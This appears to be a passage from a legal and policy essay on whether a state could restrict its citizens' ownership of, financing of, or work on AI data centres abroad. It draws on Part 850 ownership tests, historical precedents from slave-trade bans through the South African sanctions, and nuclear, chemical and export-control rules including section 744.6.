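1. The American firm has 55% of the votes in the holding company. That is more than half, so it is the parent.
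2. A parent gets credit for everything its subsidiary holds. The holding company's whole 60% of the operating company therefore counts as the American firm's.
3. Sixty per cent is also more than half, so the American firm is the parent of the operating company too.

Both foreign companies are therefore controlled foreign entities. A rule in the eCFR for measuring foreign governments' stakes uses yet another method, which treats a parent's interest in its subsidiary as 100%. The American firm's share of the data centre is 33%, 60% or 100%, depending on the method.

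Crediting a parent company with everything its subsidiary owns makes sense if the aim is to identify who controls the subsidiary, but the parent's economic share can be much smaller. In a chain of five 51% stakes, the firm at the top still counts as the parent of the company at the bottom, though its economic share is about 3.5%.

If the American firm's stake in the holding company falls to 49%, it is no longer the parent. Under the regulation, the firm then counts as owning only a proportionate part of the 60%, which is 0.49 × 0.60, or 29.4%. Neither foreign company is now a controlled foreign entity, and the American firm has no duty to police them, even though its economic share has fallen by less than four percentage points.

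The table shows whether the operating company counts as American under each test.

| Test | American firm holds 55% | American firm holds 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | No, it belongs to B | No |
| Headquarters | Only if its managers run it from the United States | The same |
| Majority of the economic interest | No (33%) | No (29.4%) |
| Majority at each level, as in Part 850 | Yes (60%) | No (29.4%) |
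| Actual control | Yes | Yes if the other 51% is scattered among passive investors, no if one rival holds it |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Yes | Probably not, unless the holding company's own headquarters is American |

The American firm can still be a parent under Part 850 with a 49% stake. A firm is also a parent if it has more than half of the voting power on the board, so the right to appoint four of the holding company's seven directors would make the American firm the holding company's parent again. The regulation also adds direct holdings to indirect ones. If the American firm bought 21% of the operating company from the sovereign fund, its total holding in the operating company would be 50.4%, and it would be that company's parent even if it were not the holding company's parent.

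The American firm also remains a U.S. person regardless of what it owns. If Congress banned Americans from owning more than 10% of a large foreign data centre, directly or indirectly, a 49% stake in the holding company would be as illegal as a 55% stake. Whether the firm counts as a parent company matters only for rules about what the foreign companies themselves do.

### Funds, lenders and American managers

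Investment funds separate money from control more sharply than most companies do. The investors, called limited partners, provide nearly all the capital but make almost none of the decisions, which are left to a general partner or an investment adviser. Part 850 counts both the general partner and the adviser as parents of the fund, however little of the money is theirs. For example, a Cayman Islands fund with a New York adviser and only Gulf investors could replace the American firm as the 55% shareholder. The adviser would then be the parent of the fund and of both companies below it. If London managers ran the fund with money from American pension schemes, there would normally be no American parent.

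Which fund a compute rule should cover depends on the rule's aim. To influence how the chips are used, a home state needs to regulate the New York adviser. To stop American money from paying for chips abroad, it needs to regulate the pension schemes, which it can do directly because they are U.S. persons. Part 850 partly does this by covering certain investments by limited partners in foreign funds, but it exempts partners who commit no more than $2 million or who have a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for restricted deals. Publicly traded shares are also exempt unless they carry more than the usual minority rights, so ordinary savers are largely unaffected.

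The American bank in the example project is a U.S. person, and so are its foreign branches. A separate subsidiary of the bank in state C would instead be a controlled foreign entity. Under Part 850, an ordinary loan does not count as an investment unless it gives the lender rights like an owner's, such as a share of profits or seats on the board. But if the holding company had pledged its 60% of the operating company as security and the bank seized those shares after a default, the bank would have acquired them and become the operating company's parent, even though it had meant only to finance the data centre.

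Part 850 also covers Americans who run foreign companies. A U.S. person who is an officer or director of a foreign company, or has other executive responsibilities there, may not knowingly direct a transaction by that company that would be illegal for an American. Suppose a compute rule copied this, the American firm held 49%, and the holding company's chief executive was an American living in C. She could not approve the purchase of another 10,000 chips, although the holding company could still buy them. She could comply by recusing herself, which means leaving the decision, the documents and the negotiations to her foreign colleagues. An American engineer who installed the chips would not be directing the purchase, because she has no part in the company's decisions.

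## Earlier limits on what citizens could own or finance abroad

A ban on Americans owning data centres abroad would apply an old legal method to a new subject. The United States and Britain have both forbidden their citizens to own, buy or finance certain things in countries where local law allowed it. Examples include bans involving slaves, gold, factories and shares. The slave-trade laws are relevant to computers only for their legal technique, but they are the oldest and best-documented test of it.

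### American shares in slave ships

In May 1800 the U.S. Congress made it unlawful for citizens, or anyone else living in the United States, to hold any property, "directly or indirectly", in a ship that carried slaves from one foreign country to another. The ban applied even if the ship never visited an American port and the owner never went aboard.

An owner who broke the law lost his share of the ship and owed twice that share's value, plus twice the value of his interest in the people the ship carried. A merchant with a quarter of a $20,000 ship would lose the $5,000 share and owe at least another $10,000. Congress used financial rewards to help find violators. The forfeited share went to whoever sued for it, and informers received half of most other forfeitures. The navy could also seize the ship, and the naval officers and crew who did so divided the proceeds. Americans who worked on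 slave ships, including foreign ones, risked two years in prison.

Enforcement still needed willing officials. Charles Collins, the customs collector from 1804 in Bristol, Rhode Island, a centre of the slave trade, had owned shares in slave ships. American involvement lasted for decades. In 1845, President John Tyler was still raising the abuse of the American flag in the illegal slave trade to Brazil, as Mulhern (2018) recounts in *After 1833*, a history of British involvement in Brazilian slavery.

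The act is a useful precedent for an ownership rule because having a share was itself the offence, whether or not the owner had bought, voted or managed anything. But the American navy could stop a ship on the high seas, whereas a data centre stays in its host state.

### British slaveholders in Brazil

Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, but British subjects went on owning slaves elsewhere. British-owned mines in Cuba and Brazil were the largest slave enterprises in the western hemisphere around 1840, according to *Brazilian Gold, Cuban Copper and the Final Frontier of British Anti-Slavery*.

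An act of 1824 forbade British subjects to trade in slaves or to lend money, supply goods or provide insurance for the trade. Prosecutors had to prove that a supplier or lender had acted "knowingly and wilfully", which was very difficult. In 1838 British officials in Rio de Janeiro reported that British merchants were selling goods to slave traders on credit, with repayment depending on the voyage's success. When the Foreign Secretary, Lord Palmerston, asked for evidence against the merchants, the officials backed away from the accusation. The same goods were also sold in ordinary trade, so a merchant could say he knew nothing about the voyage.

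It was also unclear whether the 1824 act covered a British planter who bought a slave inside Brazil. Parliament settled this in 1843 with *An Act for the more effectual Suppression of the Slave Trade*, which extended the prohibitions to British subjects "wheresoever residing or being", including in foreign countries. From 1 November 1843, a British subject who bought a slave in Rio committed the same offence as one who did so in a British colony.

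The act left four large gaps:

- Owners could keep the slaves they lawfully held when the act passed, and could sell them.
- They could acquire more by inheritance or marriage, and sell those too.
- Investors could go on trading shares in slave-owning companies that already existed.
- Nothing in the act stopped a British company from hiring slaves from somebody else.

Mulhern shows that mining companies and their allies in Parliament had lobbied for much of this. They also got rid of a clause that would have required the inspection and registration of workers at British-owned mines. Bankers defended loans secured on slaves. The act protected existing loans, but the legal status of new ones was unclear until 1847, when Palmerston told British consuls that a creditor could neither accept slaves in payment nor have a debtor's slaves auctioned. A British lender might therefore hold security that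 it could not lawfully use.

The St John d'el Rey Mining Company, a London company with a gold mine at Morro Velho in Brazil, relied heavily on the gap for hiring. Campbell (2015) traces the case in *Making Abolition Brazilian*. In June 1845 the company signed a contract in London to hire 385 slaves for fourteen years from another British mining firm, which had failed. They had worked at the Cata Branca mine, and 76 were children. The contract required the adults to be freed in 1859 and the children at 21, but St John d'el Rey kept them enslaved. It later produced a second contract, supposedly from 1857, which required it only to free them at the same rate as its own slaves. Nobody had registered that contract in Brazil or London. By the 1860s the company held about 1,400 slaves.

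British law did very little to stop British subjects in Brazil from dealing in slaves. Consuls had to display the 1843 act in their offices and report violations, but they had no power to investigate. One consul, Beverley Newcomen, complained in 1846 that Brazilian registration was patchy and that he could not count on the local authorities for information. He had reported two British subjects for transferring a slave to settle debts. A government lawyer thought them guilty on the face of it, but neither seems to have stood trial. In 1855 the British consul in Pará bought three enslaved children and received a reprimand.

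The company was finally exposed through an 1871 Brazilian law that required owners to register their slaves. St John d'el Rey did not own the Cata Branca workers, so its director, who was also the British vice-consul, registered them in the name of the defunct firm. A Brazilian named Antonio Carlos Rebello Horta reported the false entry to a judge. Joaquim Nabuco, an abolitionist deputy, raised the case in the Brazilian parliament in 1879, and that October a Brazilian court declared the workers free. The company released them in December, before a higher court had confirmed the ruling, because they had begun to revolt. By then 123 of the original 385 were left, and most of the others had died.

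In England, the Attorney-General called the directors' conduct "very reprehensible" in 1882 but saw no chance of convicting them. That July, the government told Parliament that the company had freed its slaves, according to Hansard, the official report of debates.

The permission to sell also led to a legal dispute. When another British mining company in Brazil closed, its liquidators wanted to sell about 400 slaves to a buyer named Santos. Hansard for July 1859 records three conflicting legal views of the plan. Appeal judges allowed the sale. The government's lawyers thought the company could sell the slaves it had held before the act but not children born to them later. Then another court held that the company had owned all of them illegally from the start. Lord John Russell, the Foreign Secretary, said the government had no plans to repeal the clauses on sales. According to Mulhern, a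 higher court reversed the ruling against the company a year later and the sale went ahead, although Russell considered it illegal. Santos then proposed to lease the slaves to St John d'el Rey.

A compute rule with the same gaps would fail in the same way. If Congress forbade American companies to own chips abroad but not to rent them, the American firm in the example project could sell the site to a local buyer and rent all 50,000 chips back. Contractors are another gap. When a British-owned railway in Brazil promised to use only free labour in the 1850s, its British contractors hired slaves, and the consul found that the promise bound only the company. The work of a data centre can be divided among even more parties.

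Mulhern blames both the lawmakers' ambivalence and the practical difficulty of enforcing British law in Brazil. The ambivalence mattered more in the St John d'el Rey case, because the act did not forbid the contract, even though it was signed in London, where enforcement was easy. Parliament has since removed the exceptions for sales and inheritance. The clause that applies the ban to British subjects everywhere is still in force, according to the current text of the UK Parliament's *Slave Trade Act 1843*.

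### Gold in foreign vaults

In 1933 the United States required people to hand in most of the gold coins, bullion and gold certificates they held in the country. An order by Roosevelt that year also required a licence to acquire gold "in the United States". Americans could therefore keep gold they held abroad and buy more there.

That freedom lasted for 27 years. By late 1960 foreign governments were exchanging large sums of dollars for American gold, and private buyers in London had briefly pushed the price well above the official $35 an ounce. In January 1961 President Eisenhower extended the ban to gold that Americans held abroad and gave them until June to dispose of it. Collectors' coins were exempt until July 1962, when Kennedy's *Executive Order 11037* (1962) extended the ban to coins held abroad. Owners of coins already abroad could apply for a licence to hold them, sell them or bring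 them home, but the licences ran only until 1 January 1963.

The ban on owning gold abroad applied to everyone subject to American jurisdiction, including companies. Enforcement was very weak outside the country because gold has no owner's name on it, Swiss banks kept their clients' secrets, and American officials could not search a foreign vault. A cautious bank or company would obey because it was audited and had a reputation to protect, but a private owner who said nothing ran little risk.

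American gold reserves kept falling for the rest of the decade, mainly because foreign central banks, to which the ban did not apply, continued to convert their dollars. President Nixon ended those conversions in 1971. Congress later restored the right to own gold, and an order of 31 December 1974, reproduced by the Office of the Federal Register (1974), dealt with the whole series of gold orders, including those of 1961 and 1962.

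The gold orders are the closest American precedent for making people give up foreign property that they had bought lawfully and were keeping. The orders set a deadline and allowed temporary licences, which a compute rule could copy. They also extended a domestic ban to stop Americans from doing abroad what they could not do at home. An ownership rule that accompanied a federal limit on AI training would likewise extend a domestic restriction abroad. It would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a 70-megawatt data centre is harder to hide than gold, though an owner could still use a chain of companies to conceal their ownership.

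### A tax on foreign shares and bonds

President Kennedy proposed the Interest Equalization Tax in July 1963 to reduce the outflow of dollars by making foreign investments more expensive. Congress passed it in 1964 and backdated it to the proposal, so that investors could not avoid the tax by buying while it debated the bill. *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964), the Senate Finance Committee's record of the hearings, includes the bill's title, which gives its purpose as equalising the cost of long-term finance in the United States and abroad.

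An American who bought foreign shares from a foreigner paid a tax of 15% of the price. The tax on bonds rose with the time left to maturity, from 2.75% for a three-year bond to 15% for the longest. Interest rates were lower in New York than in Europe, and the tax was meant to cancel about one percentage point of that difference. The tax rates on bonds followed from this aim, since an extra point of interest each year is worth about 2.75% of the loan today if it is paid for three years, and about 15% if it is paid for nearly thirty. Congress and the President later changed the tax rates several times.

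The tax had many exemptions. The encyclopedia article *Interest Equalization Tax* lists several, including investments in developing countries, new Canadian securities and purchases that gave the American 10% or more of a foreign company's voting stock. Because of this last exemption, the tax did not cover direct investment, which means buying or building a business to have a say in running it. In the example project, the American firm's 55% of the holding company would have been exempt, while an American saver who bought 1% would have owed the tax. Bank loans were also largely exempt until 1965, when President Johnson extended the tax to many loans of a year or more.

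Enforcement was fairly easy, because American brokers and banks handled most of the purchases and kept records of them. Foreign borrowers did not need to evade the tax, since they could borrow dollars elsewhere. Barrett, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that European borrowers' costs in New York rose substantially after mid-1963, which made a larger European capital market more urgently needed. That market was the Eurobond market, in which borrowers sell bonds outside the country whose currency they use. The tax did not create it, since an Italian motorway company had sold the first well-known Eurobond, for $15 million, a few weeks before Kennedy's announcement. But the tax brought many borrowers to the market, and not all of them returned to New York when the tax ended in 1974.

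The Interest Equalization Tax was aimed at money, which borrowers could also get from other lenders. An important difference with a tax on American-owned data centres abroad is that an American company that designs and runs a data centre would be harder to replace than a lender. The American bank in the example project, however, is in much the same position as lenders under the earlier tax. If Congress taxed the bank's loan, the operating company would look for a bank in London or Singapore.

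### The 1968 limits on direct investment

Congress had exempted stakes of 10% or more, which left American companies free to build factories abroad. The government first asked them to limit such investment under a "voluntary" programme, which the Commerce Department ran from 1965 to 1967 (Ellicott, *United States Controls on Foreign Direct Investment*). On New Year's Day 1968 the government made the limits mandatory under an emergency statute from 1917.

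The order, Johnson's *Executive Order 11387* (1968), applied to any person subject to American jurisdiction who had at least 10% of the voting securities, capital or earnings of a foreign business. The tax stopped applying at that same 10% stake. The American firm's 33% interest in the example project would have been above the order's threshold.

The regulations sorted countries into three groups and limited what each company could invest in a group each year to a percentage of its average yearly investment there in 1965 and 1966. The table gives the original limits, with the example of a company that had invested an average of $10 million a year in each group.

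| Group | Main countries | Limit | Allowed in 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developing countries | 110% | $11 million |
| B | Countries that depended on American capital, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, and some oil producers | 65% | $6.5 million |
| C | Most of continental Western Europe, and South Africa | 35%, from profits earned there and not from new American money | $3.5 million |

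The government soon exempted Canada. It also let companies carry unused allowances into 1969, or move them from group C to B or A, but not the reverse. Companies had to report their investments regularly to a new office in the Commerce Department. Most of those with large foreign operations were well-known firms with audited accounts and a lot to lose at home.

Companies could also comply easily by borrowing abroad, because money raised there did not count as an American outflow in the same way. Many had already used Eurobonds to stay within the voluntary guidelines, and the mandatory rules in effect forced many more to do so, usually at a higher interest rate than in New York. A company could still build the factory it had planned in Belgium and keep all the shares while obeying the order. High compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the order had reduced investment.

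The Johnson administration hoped to improve the balance of payments by about $1 billion in the first year. Foreign borrowing helped in the short run, since fewer dollars left the country when companies built abroad. But the companies later had to send dollars abroad to pay the interest and repay the loans. Meanwhile, the value of American direct investment abroad rose from about $60 billion at the end of 1967 to more than $100 billion at the end of 1973. Inflation and reinvested profits account for part of that increase, and companies might have invested still more without the controls. The limits at best slowed the growth of American ownership abroad.

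Even the government did not want to keep the controls for long. In its plan for 1969, the Cabinet Committee on Balance of Payments looked forward to removing measures that conflicted with the free movement of trade and capital, but the controls lasted until January 1974.

The programme shows that the United States can run a quota on its companies' investments in nearly every country, with different limits for friendly countries, poorer countries and everyone else. A government could set quotas on computing facilities in the same way, measured in chips or megawatts. But it would have to limit the facilities themselves, because if it limited only American money, companies could borrow the rest from foreign banks and still own the data centres.

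### New investment in South Africa

Under apartheid, South Africa's white government denied the black majority the vote and most other political rights. The U.S. Congress responded in October 1986 by passing the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act's table of contents (*Public Law 99-440*, 1986) lists bans on loans to the South African government, computer exports to it and new investment in the country.

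The investment ban covered American citizens, residents and companies. Existing owners could keep their subsidiaries, reinvest their subsidiaries' profits, and add enough money to keep them running but not to expand them. Americans could still invest in firms owned by black South Africans.

The American government put few resources into enforcement. GAO's *South Africa* (1987), a review by the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that the administration pursued the act's aims mainly through diplomacy. Two agencies checked for violations after goods had shipped, but they received no extra money for enforcement.

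Many American companies left anyway. The number with direct investments in South Africa fell from more than 260 in 1986 to 106 in 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Moves to Lure Investors After Apartheid Vote*. The act was not the only cause. Forty companies had sold their businesses there in 1985, before the act passed, as campaigners pressed shareholders and the South African economy deteriorated. From 1988 Congress also stopped companies from deducting South African taxes from their American tax bills, and Mobil gave this as a reason when it sold its South African business in 1989.

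Few factories closed when American firms left South Africa. Of the 114 that left between January 1986 and April 1988, three-fifths sold to a South African company or to their own local managers. More than half kept licensing or distribution agreements, so they still earned money from the country and their products stayed on sale. General Motors planned to sell its $176 million of assets to its local executives and lend them another $44 million to clear the business's debts. Time's *South Africa Pullout Parade* noted that such a loan might count as new investment, which was banned from 16 November 1986, so other companies had a reason to hurry.

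The largest South African companies did especially well. Summa (1988) reported that Anglo American, a mining and industrial group with about $1 billion in cash, had bought control of Barclays' South African bank and had reportedly bought into Ford's business there. The group was therefore buying from British as well as American companies, and Summa thought it was growing rich from the sales. A law meant to put pressure on the South African economy had helped to concentrate its ownership among fewer South African owners.

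The companies that stayed were also allowed to grow by reinvesting their earnings. According to GAO's *South Africa* report of 1988, more than half of the American companies had withdrawn since 1984, but American direct investment had increased by 4% because the remaining companies reinvested about $199 million of their earnings. A similar exception for data centres would let the American firm spend the example project's profits on newer chips every year without making a "new investment".

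A 1988 bill would also have required Americans to sell their existing South African investments, but it did not pass. The government lifted most of the sanctions in 1991, and Congress repealed the sanctions act in November 1993 (U.S. Code, 2020).

### Detection, other owners and allies

Three conditions explain much of the difference in results. The table combines the tax and the 1968 limits, since both were controls on capital.

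| Precedent | Could the home state detect violations? | Could others replace its citizens? | Did allies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Sometimes at sea, but rarely on Brazilian soil without Brazilian help | Yes, Brazilian and other foreign owners | Through treaties against the slave trade, but not against foreigners' existing slaveholding |
| Gold | Rarely, once the gold was in a foreign vault | Yes, anyone with money | Allied central banks helped to hold down the price, but there was no common ban on private owners |
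| Capital controls | Usually, from company and bank records | Yes as lenders, much less as owners and managers | No, and Europe's dollar market supplied the missing money |
| South Africa | Usually, for large companies | Yes, chiefly South African companies and managers | In part: the European Community and Japan adopted narrower measures |

Foreign holdings were easiest to detect when large companies kept accounts at home, as manufacturers did in 1968. The big American cloud companies are similar, and a home state could find most of their foreign data centres by asking for a list. A private investor with a stake in a shell company looks harder to detect, like the owner of gold in Zurich. The St John d'el Rey case suggests that the host state's own records can supply some of the missing information, if the host is willing to share them.

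But detection alone achieved little. The Commerce Department could see what American companies were building in Europe, but they kept building with European money. General Motors' departure from South Africa was public knowledge, but its old plant went on making cars. In each case the activity could continue because somebody else supplied the money or took over the property. Whether that counts as failure depends on the home state's aim. A state that only wants its citizens to have no part in an activity can succeed even if foreigners take their place, but a sale to foreigners doesn't help a state that wants the chips to stop running.

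Allied participation is worth seeking because it reduces the number of possible buyers, but it does not exclude local ones. In the South African case, Anglo American and the local managers could still have bought the factories even if every ally had banned all new investment, because they were South African and no foreign ownership rule applied to them. The example project already has such a buyer, B's sovereign fund.

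## Nuclear, chemical and technology laws that restrict citizens' work abroad

An American nuclear engineer needs permission from the U.S. Secretary of Energy to advise a reactor project in China, even if she owns no part of the reactor and brings no American equipment. Laws of this kind restrict what a state's nationals may do for a foreign facility because the facility itself is considered a hazard. Unlike the gold orders and the 1968 investment limits, these laws are in force today, and one already applies to some work on AI compute.

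### Nuclear technology

Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act forbids people to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material" outside the United States without authorisation. This material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Ordinary reactors produce plutonium as they run, so the section covers civil power stations as well as weapons plants. The Energy Department applies it through regulations known as Part 810. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can work out what it needs in four steps:

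1. *The person.* Part 810 covers everyone subject to American jurisdiction, including individuals, companies and universities.
2. *The activity.* The company checks a list that includes enriching uranium, making nuclear fuel, working on a reactor's core and reprocessing spent fuel. Uranium mining is not on the list.
3. *The country.* Ordinary reactor and fuel work has a general authorisation in countries that the Energy Department has approved. The company may start without asking, but must report within 30 days of starting. Anywhere else, it needs a specific authorisation first.
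4. *Sensitive work.* Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production and a few other activities need a specific authorisation in every foreign country, including Britain.

The country list is fairly broad, with 51 destinations after the Energy Secretary added Thailand in April 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally Authorized Destinations* includes Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam along with close allies, but not China or Russia.

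An applicant for a specific authorisation writes to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the system. According to the NNSA's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), a government laboratory then reviews the technology, the State Department must agree, and three other agencies give their views. The State Department also obtains written non-proliferation assurances from the foreign government, which can take an unpredictable amount of time. A compute rule could also require assurances, by letting the home state refuse a licence until host state B made promises about the site.

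The Energy Secretary approves the application if the work would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". One factor is whether the customer could get comparable help elsewhere, a test the South African sanctions did not include.

An American company is responsible for its foreign subsidiaries, contractors and licensees to the extent that it controls their activities. There is no 50% threshold like the one in the outbound investment rule, so the American firm in the example project could not escape responsibility just by reducing its stake to 49%. However, the firm might not know how much control is enough to make it responsible. Including contractors also closes the gap shown by the case of the British-owned railway in Brazil.

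Someone who deliberately breaks section 57b can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if the aim was to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Energy Department can also impose civil penalties of up to $127,973 per violation, as of 2025. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a month of unauthorised work could cost about $3.8 million.

Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a naturalised American engineer living in Delaware, recruited American nuclear experts without authorisation to help China General Nuclear Power, a Chinese state company, with its reactors and fuel. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2017, and that August a federal court in Tennessee sentenced him to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Prosecutors had also indicted the company. Ho was convicted for arranging help, so a law against owning foreign reactors would not have covered what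 he did.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad, which the nationality principle only permits. Under Article VII(1)(a), each party must prohibit natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (such as companies) on its territory from doing what the convention forbids to states, and must make it a crime. Article VII(1)(c) requires the party to extend that criminal law to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", but does not mention legal persons. A state must therefore prosecute its citizens for making nerve gas abroad, but the convention lets it choose whether to prosecute its companies for doing so.

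Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Outside the country, the act applies to British nationals and to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. It is a separate offence for a British company to construct a building anywhere in the world if it intends the building to be used to produce chemical weapons.

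The American statute makes it a crime to "own" a chemical weapon, to make one, or to help somebody else do so. But its clause on conduct abroad refers to nationals of the United States, which normally means individuals rather than companies. A compute rule with the same clause would cover an American citizen who bought a data centre in her own name but miss almost every large owner.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every member state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to prohibit others from assisting or financing them. It also requires controls on exports and related services, including finance. The resolution doesn't expressly require states to apply these laws to their nationals abroad, but it does affect decisions under Part 810. When an American company wants to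 export sensitive nuclear technology, the Energy Secretary considers whether the destination country has reported effective export controls under the resolution.

### From weapons plants to chip plants

Most American export controls apply to goods. They may not cover an American's sale of a Japanese machine to a Chinese factory if the machine contains nothing American. Section 744.6 of the export regulations was written for such cases and applies to the person instead. *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*, a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, traces the section to long-standing bans on helping foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons projects. In March 2021, the government specified what counts as help.

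The current text, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids a U.S. person to "support" such a project without a licence. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the project, including financing and negotiating. The ban also covers support for the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries.

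On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department applied section 744.6 to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. It reasoned that Americans' work there could contribute to weapons, even though most of the chips would go into phones, servers and other ordinary products. According to press reports that month, the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew employees from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, work that their Dutch colleagues could continue.

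Companies could respond to the rule by giving the work to the Dutch colleague, which risked making Americans unattractive to hire. In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a Chinese entity owns most of the company. The department said it did not want to "unduly" undermine Americans' ability to work for such companies, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Under section 744.6, an American at ASML can now do the work without a licence, while an American at a Chinese equipment maker still needs one.

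The exemption depends on a country list that can change quickly. The United Arab Emirates joined one of the friendly groups in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Americans employed by Emirati companies therefore gained the exemption without any change to section 744.6.

The chip-plant clauses still cover only people who authorise a shipment, deliver the equipment or service it. Clerical staff are exempt. Yangtze Memory survived the departures and was selling more advanced memory chips by 2023, although the loss of American help may have caused delays. The company also lost access to much American equipment in the same period, so the effect of the staff rule alone is hard to judge.

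### The 2025 guidance on AI training

In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the same reasoning to AI. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns that U.S. persons may need a licence for any support, service or employment that they know may help train AI models, anywhere in the world, for a company headquartered in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo.

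Suppose the operating company in the example project rents 20,000 chips to a Beijing laboratory for a training run. An American engineer keeps the chips running, and the American bank lends money for the expansion that the run requires. The engineer's employment and the bank's loan could both count as support, even though neither the engineer nor the bank owns any chips.

The policy statement is ambiguous about what U.S. persons have to know before they need a licence. It opens by requiring knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, but its sentence on U.S. persons mentions only knowledge that their work may assist training for a company in one of the listed countries. I think they must also know of the weapons or military-intelligence purpose, because section 744.6 itself restricts support for weapons and military intelligence, and a policy statement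 can't rewrite a regulation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* also notes that the 2025 documents are guidance. On this reading, the engineer needs no licence if the laboratory is training an ordinary shopping assistant.

But she would be unwise to rely on ignorance, because "knowledge" in the export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty for violations that rested on this wider meaning. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and individuals can face up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations, according to Mondaq (2026). A bank's lawyers might well tell it to avoid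 the Beijing laboratory altogether, whichever reading is right.

Section 744.6 was still in force in August 2026, and Morgan Lewis treated the 2025 policy statement as current that February. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips regulates the chips' export and transfer. Neither the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) nor Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a change to section 744.6 or a withdrawal of the policy statement. An American who works on a foreign data centre may therefore now have to consider both the rules on the chips and the older rule on her work.

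### Assisting compared with owning

A rule on assistance and a rule on ownership would apply to different people in the example project. The assistance rule in the table copies the definition of support in section 744.6 but extends it to any large foreign data centre. The ownership rule covers direct and indirect stakes.

| American in the example project | Rule on assistance | Rule on ownership |
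|---|---|---|
| A saver who has held 1% of the holding company for years | Probably not covered | Covered, unless small stakes are exempt |
| The American firm, if it supplies designs and staff | Covered | Covered |
| The American firm, if it only keeps its shares and collects dividends | Probably not covered | Covered |
| The American bank | Covered, because financing is support | Not covered until it takes over the pledged shares |
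| An engineer employed by the operating company | Covered | Not covered |

The American firm could escape a rule that covers only assistance by becoming a passive owner. It would appoint local managers and hire a Korean contractor to run the chips, while keeping its 55% of the holding company. It would still profit from the site, and if it kept its votes, it could replace the managers later. Congress could treat voting the shares as support, but the rule would then partly regulate ownership.

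An ownership rule has the opposite gap. If the American firm sold everything to B's sovereign fund, its engineers could stay on as employees or consultants, and the site would lose only its American shareholder. The gap matters most where skill is harder to replace than money. Ho's recruits had experience that the Chinese company wanted and could not easily hire at home. Keeping chips powered and cool is a more common skill, but relatively few people can manage a very large training run. An assistance rule aimed at those people might therefore hinder a foreign AI project more than forcing an American investor to sell.

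Restricting citizens' work on data centres abroad would also burden individuals more than restricting ownership would. A company that has to sell a data centre loses one asset, whereas an engineer barred from working on data centres abroad may have to leave her job and her country of residence. The 2023 exemption for employees of companies from allied countries was partly a response to this problem.

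American nuclear law restricts both Americans' assistance to reactors abroad, under Part 810, and foreigners' ownership of reactors in the United States, under the Atomic Energy Act. The ownership restriction helped end a project in Maryland after the American partner withdrew and left only the French company EDF. In April 2026, the nuclear regulator issued a rule exempting owners from 37 countries, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A state can enforce an ownership rule at home by refusing to license the reactor, but it does not license reactors abroad, which may be one reason Part 810 concentrates on Americans' assistance.

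### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The case for copying nuclear law is that a large AI data centre, like an enrichment plant, is expensive, relies on specialised equipment and could produce something dangerous to people far outside the host state. If a state may stop its engineers from helping with a foreign enrichment plant, it seems that it should also be allowed to stop them from helping with a foreign training run it considers equally dangerous.

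The usual objection is that most AI compute is commercial. The example project will probably be used mostly to answer customers' questions, write software and recommend videos. A law designed for bomb material would treat all of these uses as suspect.

Nuclear technology, like AI computing, is largely commercial, and Part 810's general authorisation covers most commercial nuclear work in approved countries. A rule on AI computing could likewise give a general authorisation to ordinary data centres in friendly countries and require a licence for the largest training runs everywhere.

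Section 744.6 contains an even closer precedent for dual-use facilities. Americans need a licence to support a complete plant for making listed chemical-weapons precursors in any country outside the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate their chemical and biological export controls. Some of these precursors have peaceful uses, such as in inks, and the rule applies even if the plant's owner does not intend to make weapons. The United States therefore already regulates its nationals' work on a civilian facility because of what else the facility could make.

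These precedents show that dual use doesn't rule out regulation, but they don't solve the problem of telling one use from the other. An enrichment plant looks nothing like a turbine hall, and turning a power station into an enrichment plant would take new buildings and equipment. By contrast, the example project can switch from answering questions to training a model without moving any chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates dual-use chemicals according to their purpose and whether their types and quantities fit that purpose. This test doesn't help much with chips, since 50,000 is a plausible number for both uses.

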